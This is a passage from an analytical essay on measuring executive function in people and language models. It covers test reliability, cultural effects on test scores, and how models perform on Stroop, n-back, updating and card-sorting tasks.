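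Some researchers regard executive function as largely the same thing as general intelligence. The best evidence for this view is the twin results, the card-sorting result, and the near-perfect correlations that some studies have found between working memory and intelligence. If the view is correct, an evaluator who already knows a person's reasoning score learns little from a separate executive score. An AI measure that added both scores to a total would then count roughly the same thing twice, so executive functions should get little or no separate weight.

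Others hold that executive function is partly separate. They can cite evidence that inhibition and shifting are only weakly related to intelligence in young adults, and that some patients reason well but cannot organise a morning's activities. This would justify scoring executive function separately, but not giving equal weight to every ability called executive. Working memory overlaps most with reasoning, so the case for giving it its own points is weakest. The case is perhaps strongest for organising several open-ended tasks. The AGI Score does nearly the opposite, giving 10 points to working memory and none to maintaining a goal.

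Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016) argue in *Process Overlap Theory* that general intelligence, or *g*, summarizes the correlations between test scores, as an economic index summarizes prices, and is not an ability that causes people to do well on tests. In their account, each test item draws on several processes, some executive and some specific to its content, such as verbal or spatial processing. Scores on many different kinds of test correlate because the tests involve the same executive processes.

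In the theory, strength in one kind of process cannot fully make up for weakness in another. In simplified form, the chance of solving an item is the chance of succeeding at its executive part multiplied by the chance of succeeding at its specific part. Someone with a 50 per cent chance on the executive part of a verbal problem and a 90 per cent chance on the verbal part has a 45 per cent chance of solving it. Perfect verbal ability would raise that chance only to 50 per cent, whereas perfect executive control would raise it to 90 per cent.

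On this theory, executive processes matter a great deal, but a fixed number of points represents them poorly. A severe executive weakness should lower scores on many tasks, but adding points would treat it as a small loss in one area. A profile with a minimum level for each ability would fit the theory better. It would also give evaluators a reason to test how results change as a task demands more executive control, for example when they add a distracting rule to a problem the system can already solve.

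The evidence for the theory is mixed. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* examined 12 tasks of inhibition, shifting and removal (discarding outdated information from working memory). The analysis separated general speed from the extra time needed for executive processing. General speed on the inhibition tasks correlated perfectly with general speed on the shifting tasks, but the general factors for executive processing did not correlate significantly with one another. Their correlations with fluid intelligence were also small and inconsistent, with none above 0.22 in absolute value. This is a problem for a theory that explains *g* by shared executive processes. Kovacs and Conway could reply that such tasks measure those processes poorly, but they would then need better tasks to support the theory.

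I find the middle view the most convincing of the three for adults, mainly because of the patients.

### What correlations between people leave open

Even if psychologists agreed on one of these views, evaluators could not simply copy its weights into a test for machines. Two abilities can be correlated across people without either depending on the other. Among cars on sale, engine power probably correlates with the quality of the sound system because expensive cars have more of both, but a car does not need good speakers to accelerate. Updating and reasoning might correlate in people partly because the same genes, illnesses or schooling affect both. The genetic overlap that Engelhardt and colleagues found is compatible with this, since a gene that affects the whole brain could influence both abilities without one being a component of the other.

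A weak correlation is also poor evidence that a machine can do without an ability. Inhibition may have correlated weakly with intelligence in Friedman's young adults because nearly all of them had enough of it for an intelligence test, but a machine may not have enough. Scores from language models may not even fall into the same factors as scores from people.

The injury studies come closer to showing which abilities depend on which others, but only in the human brain. In an artificial system, abilities might depend on one another differently.

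To find out what a machine needs, evaluators would have to change the machine or its task and see what fails. They could limit how much of its earlier work the machine can consult, or change a rule halfway through a task. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with and without software that preserved its reasoning between requests comes close to such an experiment. The gap between the scores is better evidence that Astra needs to retain its earlier reasoning on such tasks than any correlation between working memory and IQ in people.

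## What executive-function tests measure in people

Psychologists' factor models and the percentiles that Burnell and colleagues want to calculate for machines both start from individual people's scores on individual tests. Experimenters developed many of these tests to study how minds work in general, and those tests are much less suited to ranking individuals.

### From key presses to a percentile

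In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave students a computer version of the Stroop task, in which they pressed one of four keys to report the colour of a word. The word named its own colour on 240 trials, named a different colour on 240, and was an unrelated word such as "ship" on 240. After discarding implausibly fast presses and extreme outliers, the researchers calculated each student's score as their average response time for mismatched words minus their average for matching words.

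Suppose a student averages 640 milliseconds on matching words and 730 on mismatched ones, a slowdown of 90 milliseconds. If 70 out of 100 people in a comparison sample slow down by more than that, the student is at the 70th percentile. This one number summarizes hundreds of key presses, and psychologists usually label it inhibition.

The label is only partly accurate, because no test requires inhibition alone. Psychologists call this problem task impurity. The student also has to read, tell colours apart and remember which key goes with which colour. A poor reader may slow down very little simply because the word hardly interferes. The choice of baseline also affects the score. A matching word can speed people up, so the 90 milliseconds may combine the slowdown from a conflicting word with the speedup from a matching one. The rows of asterisks that Miyake and colleagues used as a baseline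 don't speed people up in this way.

Subtraction removes differences in general speed only if conflict adds the same amount of time however fast the person is. Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake*, note that other researchers have challenged this assumption because general processing and executive control may interact. If conflict made everyone 15 per cent slower, someone who normally takes 600 milliseconds would take 90 milliseconds longer, while someone who normally takes 900 would take 135 longer. The slower person would appear to have worse inhibition, although the two differ only in speed.

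### Why a robust effect can rank people poorly

Subtraction also tends to lower reliability, the degree to which a test ranks the same people in the same order when they repeat it. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people and not noise, so it normally runs from 0 to 1. If two conditions are equally variable and equally reliable, the reliability of the difference between them is

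(r_xx − r_xy) / (1 − r_xy)

where r_xx is the reliability of each condition and r_xy is the correlation between them. With reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, the result is 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5. Two excellent measurements have produced a mediocre one.

For example, scores in each condition might have a variance (a measure of spread) of 100, with 90 from lasting differences and 10 from noise. If the correlation between the conditions is 0.8, they share 80 of that variance. Subtracting one score from the other removes the shared part, which leaves 10 of lasting variance from each condition, or 20 in total. The noise in one condition is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it doesn't cancel and also adds up to 20. Half of the remaining variance is therefore noise. If the correlation were 0.9, only noise would remain.

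Hedge and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. In two studies, each with about 50 students after exclusions, they gave the same tests twice, three weeks apart. Besides the Stroop and go/no-go tasks, they used a flanker task, in which people report the direction of a central arrow and ignore the symbols around it, and a stop-signal task, in which people respond to a shape unless they hear a tone. The students also filled in a questionnaire on impulsiveness.

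| Test | Score | Retest reliability, first study | Retest reliability, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go | Presses when the student should have held back | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Stroop | Slowdown from conflict | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Flanker | Slowdown from conflict | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Stop-signal | Estimated time needed to stop | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Questionnaire | Sensation seeking | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The flanker result shows how subtraction can reduce reliability. In the first study, average times had a reliability of 0.74 when the surrounding arrows agreed with the central one and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the difference between those times had a reliability of only 0.40. These figures are imprecise because the study had so few students, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.40 runs from 0.12 to 0.61. Löffler and colleagues summarise a much larger review of 406 measures of executive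 functions, in which difference scores from inhibition tests had an average reliability of 0.63, compared with 0.78 for shifting and updating scores.

The effects themselves are not in doubt. In one replication project, many laboratories repeated the Stroop experiment, and all of them found the effect. Hedge and colleagues call the combination of robust effects and poor rankings a paradox. It arises because an effect is easiest to replicate when nearly everyone shows it to about the same degree, which also makes people hard to rank. In the flanker task, the typical error in a student's slowdown was only about 15 milliseconds, but the students differed so little that errors of this size were enough to change their ranking.

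For most of the main scores, even the first and second halves of a single session did not agree closely, so real changes in the students' abilities over three weeks probably don't fully explain the disagreement between sessions.

At a reliability of 0.6, a percentile is very approximate. If scores follow a bell curve, the margin of error for a student at the 50th percentile runs from about the 26th to the 74th, and it covers only two cases in three. At a reliability of 0.9, it would run from the 38th to the 62nd. More trials help, but *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* finds that a stable score may require more than one session. Group averages are much steadier, but low reliability still makes the gap between two groups look smaller relative to the spread of scores, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out in response to several researchers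 who had said otherwise.

Unreliable scores also lower the correlations between tests, which may be one reason inhibition tests correlate so weakly. Hedge and colleagues found that the Stroop and flanker slowdowns correlated at 0.14, and correcting for unreliability raised the estimate only to 0.25. Unreliability therefore explains some of the disagreement but probably not most of it. The go/no-go and stop-signal tasks, which both require people to withhold a key press, correlated at 0.52 even without the correction.

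### More reliable tests and the problem of speed

Christopher Draheim, Randall Engle and their colleagues think the tests are at fault, not the idea that people differ in control. They study "attention control", roughly the ability to keep to a goal despite distraction, and have tried to measure it without subtracting one condition's score from another's. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* (Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer, 2025) describes one of the group's designs. People had to answer before a deadline. After every 16 trials, the deadline became shorter if they had answered at least 15 correctly and longer if they had not. Their score was the final deadline. Slow answers and careless ones both lead to a longer deadline, so the design accounts for some people preferring speed and others accuracy.

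Other groups have kept the conflict in these tests but increased the differences between people's scores. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions of the Stroop, flanker and similar tests that encourage people to process the distracting information. Two of these tests gave reliable scores for individuals in fewer than 100 trials.

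The new designs seem to have improved reliability. In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave 255 students 24 tests, including six of attention control, and repeated the whole set two weeks later. The tests had adequate to high reliability, and estimates that pooled several tests of one ability were highly reliable. Robison and colleagues credit the improvement in attention-control measures partly to Draheim's modified tests and partly to new ones that Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023) presented in *Nature and Measurement of Attention Control*.

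But a reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Rey-Mermet and colleagues object that the adaptive deadline depends on a person's speed and accuracy across all trials, with or without conflict, so someone who is quick at everything will reach a short deadline. Rey-Mermet had earlier tried to remove this advantage by using trials without conflict to set each person's deadline, then counting the extra errors that conflict caused. The resulting scores did not form a coherent factor.

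Löffler and colleagues found the same trade-off between reliability and purity in their own data. They compared odd-numbered with even-numbered trials from a single session, which usually gives higher reliability than a retest weeks later. The average time on mismatched Stroop words had a reliability of 0.98, while the slowdown, calculated by subtraction, had a reliability of 0.77. For the flanker task, the figures were 0.99 and 0.66. An evaluator can get more reliable scores by skipping the subtraction, but general speed then accounts for much of what the scores measure.

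Processing speed may account for nearly everything that executive tests have in common. Löffler and colleagues used response times and errors to estimate how fast each person takes in the information needed for a decision, both in the demanding conditions of nine executive tests and in three simple tests that require little executive control. Speed on the simple tests accounted for everything that the executive tests had in common. This would fit the earlier reanalysis by Jewsbury and colleagues, which could not separate inhibition from general speed. However, the statistical model used by Löffler and colleagues fitted the data only moderately well, and Rey-Mermet and colleagues criticise studies of this type for ignoring the uncertainty in each person's estimate. When Rey-Mermet and colleagues allowed for that uncertainty in six existing datasets, they still could not find a common factor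 of attention control.

The dispute continues. Robison and colleagues cite several studies in which attention control and processing speed are related but separate, and a recent meta-analysis that supports a coherent attention-control factor. There now seems to be good evidence that psychologists can build reliable tests, but much weaker evidence that those tests isolate attention control. Whether they isolate it matters more to anyone who wants to apply the results to a machine, because a machine's speed has different causes from a person's.

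### Tests, ratings and everyday life

Psychologists also measure executive functions by asking people how often they lose track of tasks or act without thinking, or by asking their parents and teachers. In a study of children by Gerst and colleagues, teachers' ratings correlated only weakly with test scores for inhibition and shifting (0.25 for each), and not significantly for working memory or planning, according to *Do Performance-Based Measures and Behavioral Ratings of Executive Functioning Complement Each Other*. A correlation of 0.25 means one score accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

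In 2013 Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Keith Stanovich concluded that tests and ratings measure different things. *Autism Traits Predict Self-reported Executive Functioning Deficits in Everyday Life* summarises their view that tests reflect how efficiently someone's cognitive abilities work, while ratings reflect how well the person succeeds in pursuing goals. They considered both useful to clinicians. McAuley and colleagues suggested another explanation, that the testing room helps people perform by keeping distractions away and providing structure. The frontal patients who passed standard tests but could not manage a list of errands fit this explanation well.

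A teacher who rates a child sees them in one setting and may notice disruption more than quiet disorganisation. The weak agreement between tests and ratings could therefore be due to flaws in the ratings, so it helps to compare both with outcomes in people's lives.

*Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues, 2019) made that comparison with 522 adults recruited online. The participants completed 37 laboratory tasks and 22 questionnaires on self-regulation and related abilities. They also reported their drinking, smoking, drug use, weight, mental health and income, among other things. The researchers condensed these reports into eight outcomes, then checked how well the tasks and the questionnaires predicted the outcomes of people whose data they had not used to build the prediction.

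The questionnaires accounted for an average of 10 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and at most 29 per cent. The tasks accounted for an average of 1 per cent, and at most 6 per cent. Adding the tasks to the questionnaires made little difference except for income and life milestones.

More reliable measurement of the same tasks would probably not have made the predictions much better. Individual task scores were noisy. In a subgroup of 150 people who repeated all the tasks and questionnaires, the average reliability was 0.45 for task scores and 0.80 for questionnaires. But Eisenberg and colleagues had already combined the task scores into five reliable factors, and the predictions were still poor.

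The comparison favours questionnaires in one respect, because the outcomes were also self-reports. People who drink heavily may describe themselves as impulsive because of their drinking, in which case the questionnaire partly measures what it is supposed to predict. This could explain why questionnaires did better, but not why tasks did so badly. A better defence of the tasks is that smoking and obesity have many causes, so predicting them is a hard test for any measure of executive control. *Assessment of executive functions in school-aged children* cites studies that link performance tests to reading, mathematics, organisational skills and activities of daily living. Such links can be statistically significant but still too small for us to conclude much about an individual.

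### Schooling and the meaning of a score

The mathematics and reading results suggest another possibility, that the tests resemble school. In most of them, a stranger gives a child an arbitrary rule about meaningless items and then changes it. Children in industrial societies practise this kind of task for years.

Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, gave five standard tests to 283 children and adolescents from four groups. One group lived in the UK. Two came from closely related communities in the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola, but only one of the two groups attended school. The fourth group were Tsimane children in Bolivia, who went to school but usually shared no language with their teachers.

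One test was the card sort. Diamond reported that three-year-olds taking it keep using the first rule after the experimenter switches to a second. Nearly all British five-year-olds switch. The last column of the table shows how many participants over ten did not switch.

| Group | Schooling | Number tested | Over-tens who kept using the first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | High quality | 76 | None |
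| Kunene, in school | High quality | 70 | 1 of 41 |
| Tsimane | Limited | 73 | 6 of 31 |
| Kunene, not in school | None | 64 | 7 of 20 |

In another test, the children heard a list of words and repeated it. In the British group, 27 of 76 recalled more than four words, compared with 7 of 207 in the other three groups combined, even though the British children were the youngest on average. When the children had to repeat the list backwards, all the British children and 91 per cent of the schooled Kunene children managed at least two words. Most of the children without high-quality schooling did not, even after up to four explanations with examples. In a game where the children had to make the opposite hand gesture to the experimenter's, the unschooled Kunene children got about three fewer right out of 15 than British children of the same age and sex.

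Kroupin and colleagues tried to rule out misunderstanding of the tasks. At least 90 per cent of each group sorted the cards correctly by the first rule, and everyone could copy the experimenter's gestures before reversing them. They also argue that a general deficit is implausible, because ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, which surely requires more control than most British five-year-olds have. They conclude that the tests measure culturally specific skills as well as whatever control all humans share.

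They also imagine the reverse case, in which a Himba psychologist from Kunene regards herding as a basic test of attention. She would find that children in Boston herded goats very badly. A herding video game would improve their scores, but it would still measure a skill that matters more in Kunene than in Boston.

The study doesn't establish that schooling causes the difference. The Kunene children weren't randomly assigned to school, and families who send their children may differ in other ways. The UK families had volunteered for a science event at a university. Kroupin and colleagues accept that the causal role of schooling needs confirmation.

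Niebaum (2026) reanalysed the same data in a published reply, *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*. Scores on all five tests generally rose with age within the Bolivian and Kunene groups, including among children who had never attended school. Among children who had attended, those with higher scores tended to be better at mathematics and reading, and many of these links remained after Niebaum allowed for years of schooling. He accepts that culture probably explains the differences between the groups' averages, but he thinks the tests still pick up meaningful differences within each group.

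Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, welcomed this result but interpreted it differently. Mathematics and card sorting both require people to manipulate arbitrary rules, so a shared school-like skill could produce the correlation. Niebaum had no measure of these children's success outside school, so the data cannot show which interpretation is correct. Another group of critics, Mazzaferro and colleagues, had argued that tests from Western settings are invalid elsewhere. Kroupin and colleagues replied that a test can be worth giving if its demands overlap with those of a person's present or future surroundings. For example, a Himba child about to start school will soon need to follow arbitrary rules, even if they are unfamiliar now.

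For a score to mean the same thing in two groups, the test has to measure the same ability in the same way in both, a condition called measurement invariance. *Executive functions form a single construct and are associated with schooling* reports that in three large groups from low- and middle-income countries, the executive tests reflected a single common factor and had good retest reliability. But how strongly each test was linked to that factor differed significantly between the groups. Researchers could reasonably rank people within one of these groups, but directly comparing scores between groups would be risky.

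### Control as skill with particular goals

The psychologist Sabine Doebel proposed in 2020 that researchers should stop looking for a set of separate, all-purpose executive components. *Dynamic Field Theory of Executive Function* summarises her view that children learn to use control for particular goals in particular settings, drawing on their knowledge, beliefs, values and preferences. A child who waits to share a toy is using what she knows about toys, friends and fairness, but she may have little to draw on when an adult asks her to sort rabbits by colour and then by shape.

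Bardikoff and Sabbagh give a similar account of the card sort. They suggest that children get better at it as they come to understand colour and shape as separate dimensions. A child who doesn't yet understand this might fail to switch sorting rules even if she had no trouble holding back a habit.

If Doebel is right, a laboratory test will be related to everyday behaviour only where both require the same knowledge and skills. That would explain why test scores agree weakly with ratings, predict smoking so poorly, and are more closely linked to schoolwork. Eisenberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own results. They doubt that self-regulation is a single trait and suggest that it may be a label for many different interactions between people and their surroundings.

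Doebel's account has more difficulty explaining the twin study by Engelhardt and colleagues, which found a general executive ability with strong genetic links to intelligence. Shared genes could influence how quickly children acquire all sorts of skills, but she would need to show that they do. Her account also risks explaining any result after the fact, because she could attribute a correlation between two tests to shared skills and the lack of one to different skills. To make the account testable, she has to specify the shared skills before anyone sees the scores.

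### What a percentile can support

A percentile compares someone's performance on one test with that of one sample. It describes an individual roughly after a single session and better after several sessions or tests. Even then, the sample can matter as much as the performance. An eleven-year-old who keeps sorting cards by the old rule would have come last among the British children over ten whom Kroupin and colleagues tested, but about a third of the unschooled Kunene children of that age also kept using the old rule.

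Reporting only percentiles can also make tiny differences look large. In the flanker task that Löffler and colleagues used, the slowdown caused by distractors had a standard deviation of about 20 milliseconds. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person could move from the 50th to the 84th percentile by reducing their slowdown by about 20 milliseconds, an improvement few people would notice.

A high percentile on an inhibition test does not by itself show that a person has better inhibition than most people, because the score also reflects speed, reading and familiarity with tests. It is even weaker evidence that the person will stick to a plan on an ordinary day. If a percentile cannot support that prediction for the people whose scores it is based on, using it to make the same prediction about a machine requires substantial independent evidence.

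The tests are better at comparing two conditions, which is what experimenters designed them to do. Hedge and colleagues could be confident that conflicting words slow people down, even though they could not rank their students very precisely. An evaluator can use a Stroop task to find out whether conflict disrupts a system, and by how much.

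## What happens when the tests are given to language models

Several research groups have looked for this kind of disruption in language models. They first have to rewrite each test, because models can't press keys and many accept only text. Rewriting a test can remove what makes it hard for people.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They compared the results with published human data. For the Stroop, flanker, go/no-go and n-back tasks, those data came from the adults Eisenberg and colleagues had recruited online.

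### How a test changes when it becomes text

The text version of the Stroop task replaces coloured ink with a written label. For example, a model is given the word "green" labelled as red and has to answer "red". People find the original task hard because they read the word automatically. In the text version, the word and the colour are both text, so there is no obvious reason why a model would process one more automatically than the other.

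Researchers also lose response time, the measure used with humans, so they count errors instead. Errors are a poor substitute because conflict in the Stroop task mostly slows adults down and causes few errors.

The n-back task changes even more, because the earlier letters stay in the model's input. If the first three letters in a 2-back task are G, V and g, and capitals make no difference, the correct answer for the third letter is MATCH. A person has to remember the G while the V appears. The model can still read the G, along with the other letters and its own earlier answers, so it only has to count back two places and compare.

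Suppose the fourth letter is another G. The letter two places back is V, so the correct answer is NO MATCH. Psychologists call a letter like this a lure, because it matches a recent letter in the wrong position. A model that compared each letter with the one immediately before it would get both the third and fourth letters wrong. Its score would suggest a very poor memory, even though its only mistake was following the wrong instruction.

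This possibility undermines an earlier interpretation of the test. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang interpreted the drop in models' scores as *n* increases as a limit on working memory like the one in people. They looked for its cause in self-attention, the calculation that sets how much weight a model gives to each earlier part of a text. Hu and Lewis (2025) studied the same task in eight models and, as Hou and colleagues summarise it, showed that failures can come from misunderstanding the task. People usually get practice trials, which would expose such a mistake, but the 54 models got none.

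### Results from 54 models

In the Stroop test, conflict between the word and the colour reduced models' accuracy far more than people's. Models' accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent when the two agreed to 55.5 per cent when they disagreed, while people's fell from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent. On the conflicting items, models answered with the word instead of the colour 37.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for people.

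The table gives the main errors on the four tasks closest to executive function. The last column covers the nine largest models that answered without extended reasoning, each with at least 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Error | People | All 54 models | Nine largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5.1% | 37.1% | 9.4% |
| Flanker: extra errors when the neighbours conflict | 5.9% | 12.5% | 15.9% |
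| 2-back: false matches on ordinary letters | 7.1% | 32.8% | 42.2% |
| Go/no-go: presses when the answer was to withhold | 21.4% | 25.4% | 0% |

Larger models seem to do better on the Stroop task. The nine largest were only about four points worse than people, and the uncertainty is wide enough that they may not be worse at all. On the 2-back task, larger models did not reliably do better. The largest often reported a match for letters that were neither targets nor lures, which people rarely do.

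Models barely distinguished targets from lures. Their rate of reported matches was only 4.8 percentage points higher for targets than for lures, compared with 36.7 points for people. But like people, models were more likely to report a match for a lure than for an ordinary letter, so a researcher who looked only for this effect might have concluded that models do the task the way people do.

None of the nine largest models made a false alarm on the go/no-go test, but their perfect scores may reflect an ability to follow a simple rule rather than superhuman inhibition. People make false alarms because they have to respond quickly and get used to pressing. In the text version, a model reads a colour word and writes PRESS or WITHHOLD, with no deadline and no movement to hold back.

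Hou and colleagues did not test closed models, which companies offer only through their own services and which include most of the strongest systems. Only three of the 54 models tested used extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These three were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, but they were the only models that beat people at telling targets from lures. Three models are too few to establish that reasoning solves the problem, but their results make it doubtful that the average for the other 51 applies to systems that reason by default.

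### Whether there is a habit to hold back

An average Stroop accuracy of 55.5 per cent could result from every model failing nearly half of the conflicting items, or from nearly half of the models taking the instruction to mean "read the word" and failing all the conflicting items. A model that only read the word would still get every matching item right. Hou and colleagues point out that their minimum standard for the task, above-chance accuracy on matching items, therefore does not show that a model understood the task.

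A better test would first establish that the model has a habit. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) does this with word meanings. A text gives a familiar word a temporary new meaning, for example by making "doctor" stand for "forest". The model then has to use the new meaning, although "doctor" normally suggests "hospital". In the control version, "class" replaces "doctor", but the correct and tempting answers stay the same. If the model favours "forest" over "hospital" less strongly with "doctor" than with "class", the old association must be interfering.

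The paper reports interference in all 11 model settings it examined, which were drawn from four open-weight families. Measuring only accuracy can miss the effect, because a model may still choose the right answer but by a smaller margin. For most types of word pair, interference was greater where the model's normal preference for the tempting answer was stronger. This is good evidence that language models have habits that compete with instructions, and it doesn't depend on comparing models with people.

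Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan tested models on the original Stroop conflict between word and ink, using images of coloured words. Neuroscience News reports that GPT-4o named 91 per cent of the colours correctly on very short lists but only 15 per cent on lists of 40 words, and that the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 failed almost completely on longer lists. *AI fails classic attention test*, in PNAS Nexus, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given an image of ten mismatched words and no instructions, identified the Stroop test and began listing the colours, but got three of the ten wrong.

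Neuroscience News attributes the collapse to the models' training on text, which overrides the instruction as the list grows. That may be right, but models may also make errors because they have to find their place in a long list and read the colours from an image. Testing the same model on an equally long list in which the words and colours agree would help show how much of the fall comes from conflict. Luo (2025) made this kind of comparison across 108 models that process both images and text, using three classic conflict tasks and harder versions of them.

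Patel told PsyPost, in *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test*, that the Stroop task was a fitting choice because the success of language models rests on an "attention mechanism". The word "attention" is a weak reason to expect models to have the human ability of the same name. In a model, attention is the weighting calculation that Gong and Zhang studied, and it runs for every piece of text, whether or not anything distracting is present.

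### Memory for text that stays in view

Some human memory tests are almost trivial for language models because the text they have to remember stays visible to them. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026), six open-weight models could repeat a list of 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. The models also did far better than people on tests that alternate between remembering items and checking sums or sentences.

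Their advantage shrank when they had to reorder the digits. When asked to reverse a list of 15, the best of the six models succeeded 83 per cent of the time and the worst never did. Fifteen is still far beyond the human span of about five, but Hou and colleagues found that models struggled with much shorter lists. The models they tested were more accurate than people at repeating nine digits forwards (75.0 against 32.7 per cent) but less accurate at reversing three (61.1 against 96.1 per cent). A single working-memory score that combined forward and backward recall would hide this difference.

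Neither task requires updating, which means replacing old information with new. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested this with a stream of changing values for several categories. In a short example, the value of "visual art" changes from Braque to Pollock, then to Basquiat and finally to "seascape", while the values of "tools" and "landform" also change. The model has to give the latest value for each category. The full experiment used 46 categories and changed the value of each between 3 and 400 times.

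Each time the number of updates doubled, accuracy fell by roughly the same number of percentage points. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category. Accuracy also declined when Wang and Sun kept the length of the text constant, so length alone cannot explain the decline. Larger models stayed accurate through more updates, and some kept fairly high accuracy at 400, but the amount of text a model could process made no significant difference.

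This is proactive interference, the disruption of a newer memory by older ones. Wang and Sun cite earlier experiments in which the interference tended to level off in people after a certain amount of old information. They suggest that people detach outdated values from working memory and that models cannot. But it would be unreasonable to ask a person to follow 46 categories through 18,400 updates, so the two curves reflect very different demands.

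Telling the models to forget or ignore the old values barely improved their accuracy. Asking them to describe the goal of the task first did not remove the decline either, so they probably had not simply misunderstood the task. A model can evidently give an old value even when the latest one is in its prompt and it can state that the task requires the latest one.

Some of the working-memory points in the AGI Score are for plain recall. In these results, recall of visible text is the part of working memory where language models least resemble people and most easily outperform them. Good recall is poor evidence that a model can update what it holds in working memory.

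### Two opposite results on card sorting

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test keeps much of its difficulty when given as text, because the model is never told the current rule. De Langis and colleagues presented 102 cards and changed the correct rule every 10 to 15 cards. Healthy adults in an earlier study sorted 77 per cent correctly. The models scored between 12 and 53 per cent, depending on the model and the instructions. Picking one of the three rules at random for each card would give about 33 per cent.

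The models made different mistakes from people. Perseverative errors, in which the test-taker keeps following the old rule, made up 12 per cent of the healthy adults' answers but no more than 10 per cent of the answers from any model for which de Langis and colleagues report them. De Langis and colleagues explain that the models seldom learned a rule well enough to get stuck on it, so the lower rate is not evidence that they were more flexible than healthy adults.

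The researchers worked hard to rule out badly worded instructions as the cause of the low scores. One version of the instructions explained a winning strategy, which was to keep a rule after positive feedback and try a different one after negative feedback. Some models improved, but none came close to the human score. Extended reasoning did not close the gap either. One reasoning model wrote that its last answer had been correct, then raised the possibility that the rule had changed, contrary to the strategy in its instructions.

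Reasoning did help with a flanker task that used letters instead of arrows. One model's accuracy on conflicting rows rose from 47.1 to 91.0 per cent and another's from 63.8 to 98.5 per cent. The models often wrote hundreds of words to solve a problem that takes a person less than half a second. De Langis and colleagues suspect that reasoning helps more with single questions than with long tasks where the relevant information keeps changing.

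*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports almost the opposite for card sorting. The ten models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the strongest matched or exceeded the study's human sample on the text version. The models did better on card sorting than on any other test.

In this version, five correct answers in a row complete a rule, and the score for that rule is 5 divided by the number of cards used. Someone who makes one wrong guess and then sorts five cards correctly scores 5/6, or 0.83. Two wrong guesses give 5/7, or 0.71. Because a change of rule usually leads to at least one error, the average human score of 0.78 is close to what a careful player could expect.

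The disagreement most likely comes from the choice of models. De Langis and colleagues used open-weight models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, most from 2024. Haznitrama and colleagues used much stronger systems, most with reasoning switched on, and their test also changed rules after shorter runs. Their result appears to conflict with GPT-5's zero for card sorting in the AGI Score, although the two tests are scored differently. The claim that language models cannot switch rules is certainly too broad.

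Even the strong models often did badly when the same tests came as images. In a spatial working-memory task, players search boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes they have already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when text accompanied them. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to manipulate information they already have. But a model that misreads the image may not have that information, and it would then reopen boxes for reasons unrelated to working memory.

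Performance could also be erratic. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. If a person's scores varied this much, a tester would suspect illness or a broken screen. An evaluator who ran the test only once could have recorded a score far from the model's average.

The versions of the tests that were harder for people also tended to be harder for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative. The human sample had only 11 people, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern is weak evidence that difficulty for the strongest models was becoming more like difficulty for people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that their successors may do considerably better.

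### Whether the ability labels apply to models

Evaluators who group tests under a name such as "inhibition" assume that a system's score on one helps predict its score on the others. Hou and colleagues checked this assumption for five groups of tests: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (memory for particular events), social reasoning and metacognition. The cognitive control group contained the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks.

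They left out one family of related models at a time and predicted its scores from the rest. The first prediction for each task used only a general factor estimated from the other 12 tasks. The second also used the scores from tasks in the same group. If the groups reflect real abilities in models, the second prediction should be clearly better. Its error was only 3 per cent smaller, and the uncertainty range included no improvement.

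The researchers then examined all 600,600 ways of sorting the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes. About 15 per cent of these groupings predicted the scores at least as well as the psychological labels. Knowing that two tasks both measure "cognitive control" therefore did little to help predict a model's score on one from its score on the other. The general factor was more useful, accounting for 39 per cent of the variation in scores, and it rose strongly with model size.

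To check whether the method could have missed real groups, Hou and colleagues simulated scores in which the groups were about as strong as in the human data. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5 per cent of the random groupings did as well as the true one, so the method could probably have detected groups of that strength. But they don't claim that the labels are meaningless for models, and each group had only two or three tasks.

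Karr and colleagues found that inhibition tests correlate only weakly even in human adults. In the human data that Hou and colleagues used, tasks in the same group correlated more strongly than tasks in different groups, which was not true in the models. However, the difference between people and models was too uncertain to establish that this pattern is weaker in models.

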